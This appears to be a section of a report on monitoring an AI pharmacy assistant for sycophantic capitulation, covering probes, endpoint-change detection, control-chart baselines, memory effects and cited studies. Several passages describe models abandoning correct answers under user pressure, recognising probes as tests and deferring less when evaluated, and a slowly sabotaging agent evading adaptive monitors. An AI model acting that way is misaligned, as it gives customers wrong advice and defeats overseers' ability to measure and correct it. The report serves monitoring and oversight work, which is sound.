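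These numbers vary slightly from hour to hour even when the model stays the same, partly because they depend on what else the server is processing. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compared each run of 24 readings with the 24 before it. They flagged a change only when the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. None were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 were in models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

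In laboratory tests, the method could often pick up a single step of fine-tuning, a change far too small for the chain's probes to detect. Hourly tracking would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a large marketplace returned log probabilities. The method's findings are also hard to confirm. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

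B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, does not need the probabilities. It looks for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes starts its response to such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. Shaky questions make good deference probes for much the same reason. The researchers found tied prompts for roughly three quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a 23-day trial, B3IT detected eight changes. The provider explained one of them in its public changelog, which said that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

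Neither method measures deference. New server software can trigger an alert, and one change that Chauvin and colleagues flagged was probably a superficial difference in how the system turned tokens into text. Both methods can also miss a change that matters to the chain if they query the provider's endpoint directly, because this bypasses the chain's own system prompt and its customers' stored memories. An alert from either method is a good reason to run an extra round of probes that day, and its date will help if capitulation is later found to have risen.

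### Trends from one release to the next

When its provider offers a newer model, the chain will want to know whether to expect more deference. Published studies seem to conflict, mainly because they measured different things.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision, such as how to divide an investment, and said which way the user was leaning. A language model then counted the considerations in the first reply for and against the option the user favored. Every model gave more considerations for that option than against it. Among models released since 2024, the share in favor fell by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

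Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend by release date and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original one. Only three effects had grown stronger, including a form of sycophancy in which a model's praise follows the user's stated preference. Abandoning correct answers when challenged was among the 22 findings they classified as expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained.

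So newer models may support a user's plan about as much as older ones do, shift their praise further towards what the user likes, and give up right answers less often. Of these behaviours, only giving up right answers is capitulation.

Queen and Zou's label describes a trend across models, but capitulation can remain strong in some of them. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a report that UNESCO and University College London launched in November 2026. Its researchers objected to correct climate answers from 15 models, and all 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report names only two of the models and gives no individual results, so readers cannot tell whether newer models held out better. Illingworth then tried similar pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations and reports that one of the three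 gave way.

A market-wide trend is of little use in predicting the next update to one assistant. The chain still has to run its probes on the new model, preferably for some weeks before switching, while the old model is available for comparison.

### When probes stop working

A model may detect that a probe is a test and defer less to pushback than it would with a customer. Scripted conversations are easy to recognise because they tend to have perfect spelling and a quiz-like question followed immediately by an objection.

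If the model recognises the same share of probes every day, the measured rate will be too low, but it will still rise when deference grows. The greater danger is an update that makes the model better at recognising tests. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant abandons 10% of its right answers in conversations it treats as real and 2% in those it treats as tests. If it recognises a quarter of the probes, the measured rate is 8%. If an update raises that share to three quarters, the measured rate falls to 4%, although nothing has improved for customers. Even if the same update doubled the rate in real conversations to 20%, the measured rate would be 6.5%, still below the original 8%.

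The chain can make its probes harder to recognise by basing them on real customers' questions, with their typing errors and digressions, and by spreading them over the day. If the assistant's reasoning is visible, the grader can also count how often the assistant mentions a possible test. A rise in that count would make a falling capitulation rate suspect. The assistant may still recognise the probes, so the chain also needs to compare them with live conversations.

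Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could also recognise probes and keep its responses to them unchanged while altering the rest of the service. They think this is unlikely to benefit the provider, because being discovered would harm its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

A probe that exposes a weakness today may also soon stop doing so. Queen and Zou found that within 15 months of publication, most of the findings they tested had either stopped holding or weakened substantially. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict so rarely in the SycoLens replays that, at the same rate, 200 probes a day would produce one changed answer every two months. A doubling of that rate would take a very long time to notice. The chain should therefore include some harder probes from the start, with several rounds of pressure, as in the FIGS scenarios.

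Medical advice also changes, so an answer that was right when the chain wrote the probe can become wrong. If the chain publishes its questions, they may end up in a later model's training data. The chain should therefore keep them private, check the answer key regularly and replace a few questions at a time. For the first month or so, it should run new questions in a separate series alongside the old ones, so that the switch does not look like a change in the assistant.

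### What live conversations add

Live traffic contains much that a script leaves out, such as long conversations, unexpected objections and memories of earlier visits. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so they could not test the influence of memory. Probes from a fresh account can't test it either, and they will miss any increase in deference that develops as the chain's assistant learns about regular customers. Test accounts with invented histories would help, but they cannot reproduce everything that thousands of customers have told the assistant.

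The drawback of live data is that customers can change too. Suppose the assistant gives in to 20% of opposing opinions and 5% of bare challenges. If opposing opinions make up a fifth of the pushback, the overall rate is 8%. If their share grows to two fifths, the rate rises to 11%, even though the assistant responds to each kind as before. The increase still matters because more customers are losing correct answers, but returning to an earlier model would not remove its cause.

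Live conversations are also harder to grade because they have no answer key, so the grader first has to work out whether the assistant's original answer was right. Customers probably dispute wrong answers more often than right ones, so an update that improves the first answers will also change which answers meet pushback. Usable cases may be scarce. If customers dispute a right answer in 1% of conversations, the chain would have to search about 10,000 conversations to find 100 such cases.

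A live conversation also happens only once, with no neutral version for comparison, so it can show whether the assistant gave in but not whether it would have changed its answer anyway. The chain can make that comparison with replays like those in SycoLens, by running stored conversations on a private copy of the assistant with and without the customer's real objection. The conversations contain health information, so the chain would need permission to use them and would have to remove anything that identifies the customer.

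The chain can also use these replays as probes. Running the same 100 every month keeps the customers constant and uses objections people really wrote. A fresh set each month would show how the current assistant handles what customers are saying now.

### Why ratings and complaints are weak evidence

Ratings are easy to collect, but they measure approval. The customer who is wrongly told that ibuprofen and naproxen are safe together gets the answer they wanted and may well click the thumbs-up. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked favourable for a similar reason. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could distort what a person believes, values or does.

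Greater deference does not always raise ratings, however. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gave participants either a standard chatbot or a more sycophantic version, without telling them which. The standard version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning than if it did not. For the sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points. Participants given the sycophantic version rated it slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

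The choice of model made more difference. Participants rated GPT-5.2 above GPT-4o by 0.18 points for usefulness and 0.12 for enjoyment. If the effects of model and sycophancy simply add up, an update from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 that also doubled sycophancy would still raise the usefulness rating by about 0.11 points. The participants were working on set tasks in an experiment, so customers asking about their own health might react differently. But if extra deference can either raise or lower ratings, a change in ratings is not good evidence that deference has changed.

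Complaints are more useful because customers explain what went wrong. They can reveal a large change within days, as they did with GPT-4o, or a problem that nobody thought to write a probe for. Complaints that the assistant refuses to accept a correction could be an early sign of stubbornness. Capitulation is less likely to produce complaints, since a customer who talks the assistant out of a right answer usually doesn't know it was right.

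### A combination for the pharmacy chain

The chain should base its main alarm on the probes and use the other data to check them and to look for what they miss. This schedule is illustrative:

| Data | How often | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Probes through the customer app | Daily | Raising the alarm when capitulation or warranted correction changes |
| Endpoint tracking | Hourly | Dating changes to the provider's model and triggering extra probes |
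| Graded live conversations | Weekly | Finding growth that probes miss, such as growth through memory or a new user mix |
| Replays of real conversations | Monthly | Checking whether the scripted probes still resemble what customers meet |
| Ratings and complaints | As they arrive | Finding unexpected problems and ideas for new probes |

If the probe rate rises just after endpoint tracking records a change, the chain should investigate the provider's update first. If it rises without such a change, the chain should check its own system prompt and settings, and the grader. If capitulation rises in live conversations while the probe rate stays flat, the cause may be memory or a different mix of users, or the assistant may have begun to recognise the probes. If the assistant also abandons more answers in the monthly replays of the same old conversations, a change in users cannot be the whole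 explanation.

A smaller operator that can't afford all of this should start with the daily probes and read the complaints it receives, then add endpoint tracking, which costs very little. Grading even a small sample of live conversations by hand once a month would give it some chance of noticing that the probes no longer match what its customers experience.

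## Choosing the unit: the model, the user or the session

Before the pharmacy chain can draw a chart, it has to decide whether to group results by model version, customer or session. A session is one conversation, and its unit of time is the turn, which consists of one user message and the reply to it.

| Unit | Question | How time runs | What an alarm could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Has the assistant become more deferential in general? | Calendar days | Checking the latest update, and perhaps returning to the earlier version |
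| Customer | Does it yield more to this person than it used to? | Visits over months | Correcting or clearing what it remembers about the customer |
| Session | Does it yield more as this conversation goes on? | Turns | Answering again without the argument in view, or referring the customer to a pharmacist |

A change in one unit may not appear in the others. If an assistant has, since launch, become more deferential as long conversations go on, deference will rise within those sessions while the chart for the model version stays flat. Memory could make the assistant more deferential to a few hundred regular users and barely change the average across all users.

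### How resistance wears down within a session

Many of the tests described so far stop after one or two objections. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) continued the pushback for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of a false belief, never conceded and had to use a new argument each time. After reading each reply, it chose its next tactic from a list of 24, nearly all of them fallacies. The same model was also the judge. A conversation ended in collapse once the assistant asserted the false belief as a general truth; partial concessions did not count.

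The table gives the number of collapses on 100 questions that contained a false assumption. Each model's totals include two to eight conversations in which the first answer did not state the correct position.

| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 20 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
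| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

On 100 questions built on a stereotype, the same models held out better, with between 20 and 62 collapses by turn 25.

Few customers object 24 times, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with fixed scripts, the number of conversations in which DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn five fell from 50 to 20. The judging seems fairly reliable, since a person who labelled 100 replies agreed with the judge on 88. But Claude Sonnet 5 judged itself in one row of the table, which may have affected that result.

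### Comparing each turn with the usual curve

The totals in the table cannot fall, because a conversation that has collapsed stays collapsed. A rise within a session is therefore normal, and the chain has to test whether the rise is steeper than usual.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, treat the problem as survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until a death or a breakdown. Its central quantity is the hazard, which here is the chance that the assistant gives in at turn *t* if it has held its answer until then:

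*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*)

*T* is the turn at which the assistant first gives in. The chance that it has not given in after *t* turns is (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)). Conversations that end before the assistant gives in still count for the turns they lasted.

The SPINE totals give a hazard for each block of five turns. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 42 of 100 conversations in the first block, in 20 of the remaining 58 in the second (34%), in 8 of 38 in the third (21%) and in 2 of 30 in the fourth (7%). The hazard probably falls because the least stable answers collapse early, leaving the more stable ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hazard initially rose, from 51% in the first block to 86% in the second, so each model version needs its own hazard curve.

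A flat baseline can raise a false alarm when customers become more persistent but the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose the chain's assistant usually gives in to 10% of first objections, 6% of second ones and 4% of third ones. In one week, 200 customers dispute a correct answer, 80 object a second time and 30 a third. The expected number of capitulations is 200 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.06 + 30 × 0.04 = 26, or 13% of the conversations. The next week, 200 customers again dispute a correct answer, but 150 object a second time and 100 a third. The expected number rises to 33, or 16.5%. Compared with a flat 13%, this looks like growing deference, even though the assistant is as likely as before to give in to each objection. The chain should compare the second week's count with 33.

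A regression can serve the same purpose when other factors also vary. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the log odds of an event at each step as a separate baseline for that step plus the effects of other factors. The chain could include the kind of objection as a factor. In SPINE, the assistant's position weakened on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal and on 22% of turns with plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its tactics, so those turns may have differed in other ways.

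It is less clear whether a monitor can warn of a capitulation before it happens. Li and colleagues analysed 36,951 turns from nine models, each challenged up to eight times per question. Their monitor flagged most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alerts. But they built and tested the monitor on conversations containing the same eight kinds of challenge, which makes prediction easier. Tang and colleagues found that a weakening position did not reliably predict collapse, and Şenol's detectors gave no dependable warning either. The chain would be safer pooling its sessions by turn and looking for a change in the curve than relying on a forecast for any one conversation.

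### Whether a reset undoes a capitulation

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested whether telling an assistant to forget the argument works as a remedy once it has given in. The study used seven open models and two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions, for 14 pairs of model and question set. A simulated user argued for a fixed wrong answer with growing insistence. Shnaidman then tried several remedies and measured how much probability the model still gave to that answer, compared with a conversation in which nobody had argued for it.

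| Remedy | Pairs that returned to normal |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 of 14 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| A system message warns about the earlier pressure | 2 of 14 |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 3 of 14 |
| Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 of 14 |
| Replacing it with a fresh statement of the task | 12 of 14 |
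| Removing the argument altogether | 14 of 14 |

For Mistral-7B on the harder question set, the wrong answer had a probability of 9% without pressure and still had 75% after a request to ignore the pressure. In the five worst-affected pairs, the excess probability averaged 46 percentage points with the whole argument in place and 28 after Shnaidman removed all but its mildest part. The excess disappeared only when the whole argument was removed.

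The standard for recovery was strict. Qwen2.5-14B failed it on the easier questions with an excess of 3.7 points, against a limit of 2.5. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and current commercial assistants may recover better. Still, the contrast between instructions and deletion is large enough to guide the chain's response. SPINE gives another reason to expect deletion to work. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning at the moment of collapse, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and question type.

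Deleting everything would delete good reasons too. If a customer has mentioned taking warfarin, a fresh answer that ignores the warfarin could be dangerous. The chain could instead put the customer's original question and stated facts into a new context, along with the relevant package leaflet. In Shnaidman's experiments, adding trusted evidence raised accuracy from 37% to 93% even when the argument remained in the context. That evidence came from the answer key, so a leaflet that covers the question less directly would probably help less.

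### Whether memory makes an assistant more deferential

Removing an argument from one conversation does little if memory brings it back in the next. A memory system typically extracts short notes from past conversations and places the relevant ones before a new question. In 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly affected sycophancy, but most later studies have found that it increases sycophancy, by very different amounts.

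Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and condensed each student's history into a memory profile. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which the person asking was in the wrong, and measured the share of replies that did not suggest that person was at fault. The profile raised that share by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. In the first three models, the full conversation history raised it by only 2 to 12 points. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the profile's contents.

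A larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so extra text alone does not explain the rise. When that technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the rise was only 2.4 points.

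The effect of memory also depends on the topic. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who expressed a misconception in a conversation and later asked a related question. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the one the misconception favoured in 5.7% of cases when it saw the old conversation in full, and in 18% to 41% when it used one of three commercial memory systems. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. The pharmacy chain's questions are closer to science and medicine, but an incorrect memory can do more damage in other models. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed an incorrect but familiar memory before factual questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate rose from 24% to 52%.

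Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to the notes, which tend to keep what the user believed and omit the assistant's correction. With the memory system Mem0, whether the assistant had disagreed at the time made almost no difference on moral questions. If the user had admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42% to 7%. But retractions rarely worked in Shnaidman's tests, where the whole argument stayed in context. The difference may arise because a memory system can record the retraction and drop the argument.

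Personal context can increase some kinds of deference and reduce others. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalised replies gave more emotional validation but, in open-ended advice, accepted the user's framing of the problem less often. Clearing a customer's stored memory can also remove information that helps the model correct its errors. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, correct stored beliefs led models to fix 72% to 87% of their wrong answers to moral questions.

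All these studies compare replies with and without personal context. None follows the same people for months, so they do not show whether deference keeps growing as memories accumulate. Most also measure how often the assistant agrees with a belief the user has already expressed, rather than how often it changes its answer when the user pushes back.

### How long it takes to see a change in one customer

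The direct way to find out is to keep a chart for each customer. Suppose a regular customer disputes two correct answers a week and the assistant gives in 18% of the time. This rate is illustrative, and higher than the 10% in the probes because real customers can object more than once. The table shows roughly how many graded pushback events a CUSUM chart would need to detect a rise. The section on running the chart explains the approximation used.

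| Rise in capitulation | Average run length of 1,000 events | Average run length of 73,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| From 18% to 24% | 610 events (6 years) | 990 events (nearly 10 years) |
| From 18% to 50% | 26 events (3 months) | 42 events (5 months) |

A false alarm every 1,000 events means one in almost ten years for a single customer, but about 73 a year across 700 such customers. Reducing that to one a year would take an average run length of 73,000 events. The approximation is cautious. For the smaller rise, a finely tuned threshold could cut the figures to about 150 and 500 events, but 500 events still take almost five years, and a chart that slow would mix data from many versions of the assistant.

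Patient death rates for individual surgeons present the same difficulty. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, examined the figures that England's health service publishes. Over three years, the median surgeon had 55 colon cancer operations on record, and the national death rate was 3%. If a surgeon's true rate was three times that, 55 operations gave only about a 20% chance of detecting it. The researchers conclude that a normal-looking result is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance, and recommend analysing rare events mainly by hospital. Likewise, a chart for one customer that raises no alarm would not be reliable evidence that the assistant's deference is stable.

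The chain could also test the effect of memory without waiting for customers to object. With a volunteer's permission, it could copy the stored memory to a test account and run the 200 daily probes with and without it. For a capitulation rate near 10%, the difference between the two runs would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect effects as large as those Jain and colleagues reported, and averaging over a few dozen volunteers would reveal smaller ones. The chain could also keep January's copy and run it again in June alongside a new one, on the same version of the assistant, to see whether the newer memories produce more capitulation.

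### Pooling customers without overcounting

To chart the model version, the chain can pool events from all its customers and collect 1,000 in weeks or days. But the events are not independent, because a customer who objects forcefully on Monday will probably do so again on Thursday, and the same memories may influence both replies. Five events from one person therefore contain less information than five from different people.

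Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of events per customer and *r* is the correlation between events from the same customer. With *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.2, *D* is 1.8, so 200 events from 40 customers carry about as much information as 200/1.8 = 111 independent events. For a capitulation rate of 10%, this raises the standard error from 2.1 to 2.8 percentage points. If the chain ignores the correlation and sets its limit three standard errors above the baseline, using the smaller figure, the limit is only 2.2 true standard errors above it. A daily test that should give a false alarm every 741 days would then give one about every 79 days.

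The value of *r* has to come from the chain's own data. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, so 0.2 is a fairly cautious starting point. Even a weak correlation matters when each customer contributes many events. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 items per group and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal size. It also warns that the correction is only a rough guide for counts of successes and failures.

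The average number of events per customer can understate the design effect when a few customers object far more than the rest. If 150 customers contribute one event each and one customer contributes 50, the average is 1.3, which gives a design effect of about 1.07. The proper value of *m* is the sum of the squared counts divided by the total, (150 + 2,500)/200 = 13.25, which gives a design effect of 3.45. A simple remedy is to grade at most one or two events per customer each week.

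The chain can also avoid choosing *r* by calculating clustered standard errors, which use the similarity observed within each group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for related test questions. When there are few customers, even the right effective sample size is not enough. In simulations, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that accurate intervals for texts grouped by person also require an adjustment to the degrees of freedom, which widens the intervals.

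### Segments, and the privacy cost of going further

A segment is a group of customers or conversations that share something relevant, such as language, topic, product or account age. A segment with 100 graded events a week would take ten weeks to reach the 990 events needed to detect the smaller rise, or 18 weeks with a design effect of 1.8. The jump to 50% would show within a week. Monitoring by segment is slow for the smaller rise but feasible, and it could expose a problem that affects only Polish speakers or only questions about children's doses. The chain should choose a few segments in advance to limit false alarms.

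Account age is the most useful segment for studying memory. If the assistant capitulates more often to customers who joined two years ago than to new ones, accumulated memory is one possible cause. Another is that customers who like an agreeable assistant stay longer. Following everyone who joined in a given month only reduces this problem, because some of them will leave. The tests with volunteers' memory are therefore a necessary check.

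How much people use the assistant can also matter. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signals in conversations. They did not measure deference, but their result is a reason to monitor heavy users as a separate segment.

To study changes over time, the researchers linked each user's conversations through internal identifiers. Automated classifiers labeled the conversations, and the researchers stored only the labels for the study, not the text. This keeps people from reading users' conversations, but in a pharmacy the labels themselves could be sensitive, for example if they show that someone has disputed advice about antidepressants nine times.

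*Clio* (2024) describes a stricter limit. Its system for analysing conversations with Claude discards any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts. The chain could apply the same rule to its segments, which would rule out charts for single customers. Session monitoring can be more private still, because the chain can delete the link to the customer when the conversation ends and keep only the counts for each turn.

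A ban on individual charts would leave one gap, because the chain could miss a large rise in deference that affects only one person. A chart could detect a jump from 18% to 50% within months, and such a jump could matter a great deal to someone who asks about medicines every week. The chain could offer these customers an opt-in chart, with the results stored on their own device and an alarm that comes with a suggestion to clear the assistant's memory or speak to a pharmacist.

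## Setting the baseline and checking the measuring instrument

The pharmacy chain has a capitulation rate for each morning, but it can't tell whether 13% is high until it knows the usual rate and how much that rate varies from day to day. Process control therefore has two phases. In Phase I, the chain analyzes the results of a reference period together to work out the baseline. In Phase II, it compares each new result with that baseline. Most research deals with Phase II. In *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring*, Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues (2014) note that this research usually assumes a good reference sample already exists. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) add a phase at the start to check the measurements and one at the end to keep the baseline up to date.

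### Turning a reference period into a baseline

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) gives a common guideline of taking 20 to 25 samples of four or five measurements each from a steady period. It adds that most users assume the period was steady without checking properly. The chain's probes give 6,000 results in 30 days, so the standard error of an average rate near 10% is about 0.4 percentage points. Limits estimated from a sample still make some charts alarm too quickly and others too slowly, according to *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026), so the alarm threshold has to allow for this.

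The chain could collect 6,000 results in one afternoon, but they would not show how the rate changes over weeks. Jones-Farmer and colleagues recommend a baseline period long enough to include both short-term and long-term variation.

Next, the chain plots the 30 daily rates in order and investigates any that lie more than three standard errors from the average. Even a steady process has about an 8% chance of producing at least one such point in 30, so the chain should delete a day only if it has found and fixed the cause. For example, it should delete a day with a 19% rate if a faulty version of the app, since fixed, left out the system prompt that day. An unexplained 17% on another day should stay in the baseline because it may be part of the normal variation, and deleting it would make the limits too tight.

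The chain also has to check for a sudden change in the rate within the period. Suppose the rate averages 9% for the first 15 days and 11% for the last 15. Every day might look normal on its own, but a baseline of 10% would be wrong for both halves. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, which is suspicious but not conclusive if the chain tried every possible day as the dividing line. The chain should find out what happened around day 16 before averaging over the whole period.

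The day-to-day spread should come from the data as well as from the textbook formula, which gives 2.1 points for 200 independent conversations at a 10% rate. Asking the same questions every day reduces the spread from sampling, to 1.9 points with the earlier mix of 175 firm questions and 25 shaky ones. Changing conditions on the provider's servers can add to this. If they typically move the rate by 1.5 points, the total spread is 2.4 points.

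Live conversations may also follow a weekly cycle. If customers who write at weekends object more forcefully, the capitulation rate might be 9% on weekdays and 12% at weekends, and a chart with a single baseline would show an apparent rise every Saturday. The chain can instead plot the difference between each day's rate and the rate expected for that day of the week. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise using the first part of the reference period to estimate such a pattern and the second part to measure how much results vary around it.

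Model releases cause slower changes. If the provider updates the model every ten weeks, a 30-day period may cover only one version, which is too few to show how much the rate normally changes between versions. Where older dated versions are still available, the chain can run its probes on several of them to measure this. It should estimate a separate rate for each version, because pooling the results would hide any jumps between versions.

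Before the reference period starts, the chain should freeze the measuring instrument, which consists of the questions, objections, answer key, grader and grader's instructions. The assistant's system prompt and settings should change whenever they change for customers, since they are part of what the chain is monitoring, but the chain needs to log them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends storing the model identifier and the time with every test result. Its authors saw why this matters when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all their tests one day and a version that failed one the next day.

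### Fixed, rolling and reset baselines

A fixed baseline is set during the reference period and does not change afterward. A rolling baseline is the average of the most recent days, for example the last 30. A release-reset baseline starts over whenever the model changes.

Suppose the assistant's true capitulation rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a day, perhaps because memories accumulate. The table compares this rate with a fixed baseline and with the average of the previous 30 days, ignoring random variation.

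| Day | True rate | Gap from fixed baseline | Rolling baseline | Gap from rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.5% | 1.5 points | 10.7% | 0.8 points |
| 60 | 13.0% | 3.0 points | 12.2% | 0.8 points |
| 120 | 16.0% | 6.0 points | 15.2% | 0.8 points |
| 200 | 20.0% | 10.0 points | 19.2% | 0.8 points |

The rate doubles, but it never rises more than 0.8 points above the rolling baseline, because the middle of the window is only about 15 days old. By day 120, a daily test with a limit three standard errors above the fixed baseline would raise an alarm on more than four days in ten. With the rolling baseline, the same test would raise an alarm only about once every 200 to 270 days, and staff could easily mistake it for a false one.

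A chart that adds up evidence, such as CUSUM, does not solve this. CUSUM subtracts a small allowance from each day's excess so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. A chart designed to find a rise of one standard error usually subtracts half a standard error a day. The gap here is less than 0.4 standard errors, so on average it doesn't build up either. More generally, Helm and colleagues prove that a rolling window of *w* observations gives a chart extra power to detect a lasting step for only *w* observations. After that, the window contains only observations at the new level, and the alarm rate returns to normal.

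They nevertheless developed charts with rolling limits, which they call adaptive control charts, because fixed limits failed in their setting. They simulated five language-model agents that asked one another questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that kept their first stored answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, so a useful agent had to keep learning. A chart with limits fixed early on raised repeated alarms about agents that were learning as they should. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided these false alarms. But when one agent slowly began to give useless answers, those limits moved with the change, and the other agents' accuracy declined and stayed lower.

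Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every slow saboteur. The pharmacy chain's problem is easier, because an assistant has no legitimate reason to become more willing to abandon right answers. When medical advice changes, the chain should correct the answer key and leave the baseline alone. The case for a rolling baseline is therefore weak for capitulation probes, though stronger for measures that ought to change, such as how often customers ask about a new medicine.

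Resetting the baseline at each release can also hide a gradual rise. If six updates in a row each add one percentage point, capitulation rises from 10% to 16%, but no single comparison shows more than a one-point increase because each new baseline includes the earlier ones. Resetting also takes time, and at GPT-4o's pace of about one major update every ten weeks, 30-day reference periods would take up about 40% of the year. Self-starting charts skip the reference period and update their estimates with each new result, but Jones-Farmer and colleagues warn that they work poorly if the process is already unstable or shifts early on, which is a real risk just after a release.

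| Baseline | What it detects well | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Steps and slow ramps | A rate that was too high from the start | Repeated alarms after a change the chain has accepted |
| Rolling | Sudden jumps, while the window still contains older days | Slow ramps | Little upkeep |
| Release-reset | Growth between releases | Jumps at a release and small rises that add up | A new reference period each time |

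The main alarm should use the fixed baseline. After a release, the chain can add a reset baseline once someone has compared the old and new versions on the same probes and accepted the difference, but it should keep the original on the chart. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest regularly checking a baseline against recent data that raised no alarm. If deference is rising slowly, such data can already be well above the starting point, so the chain should also check how far each revision moves the baseline from the original.

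### An absolute limit beside the baseline

A steady rate can still be too high. In the FIGS scenarios, models gave in to empty pressure far less often under a system prompt that put accuracy first than under an ordinary one. If an operator used the rate under the ordinary prompt as its baseline, the chart could show no alarms even though the assistant was much more deferential than it needed to be.

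Factories distinguish control limits, which describe what a process normally does, from specification limits, which state what the product must achieve. Chishti and colleagues apply specification limits to language models. For a coding assistant, they suggest requiring a pass rate above 95% on complex database code, perfect formatting and no security violations. They admit that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition.

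The chain can base its limits on the harm to customers. If customers dispute 1,000 right answers a month and the assistant gives in 10% of the time, 100 people leave with the wrong advice. The chain might accept a rate of at most 12% overall, and at most 2% for questions where wrong advice could put someone in hospital. A single day's results are too noisy to test these limits, but a monthly average is precise enough. If 40 of the daily probes concern dangerous mistakes, a month gives 1,200 results, and at a rate of 2% the standard error is 0.4 percentage points.

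### Testing the instrument on known changes

A flat chart is reassuring only if its readers know how large a change the probes and grader would detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, determines this the way a laboratory checks a scale, by measuring an unchanged object twice and then measuring known weights. The object here is a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways.

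Kaplan tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it replies, while Llama 3.1 8B always answers directly. The main set of probes tested whether the model turns down resources or access its task does not require, using 30 questions in six wordings each. Two other sets tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. Another language model labelled the replies.

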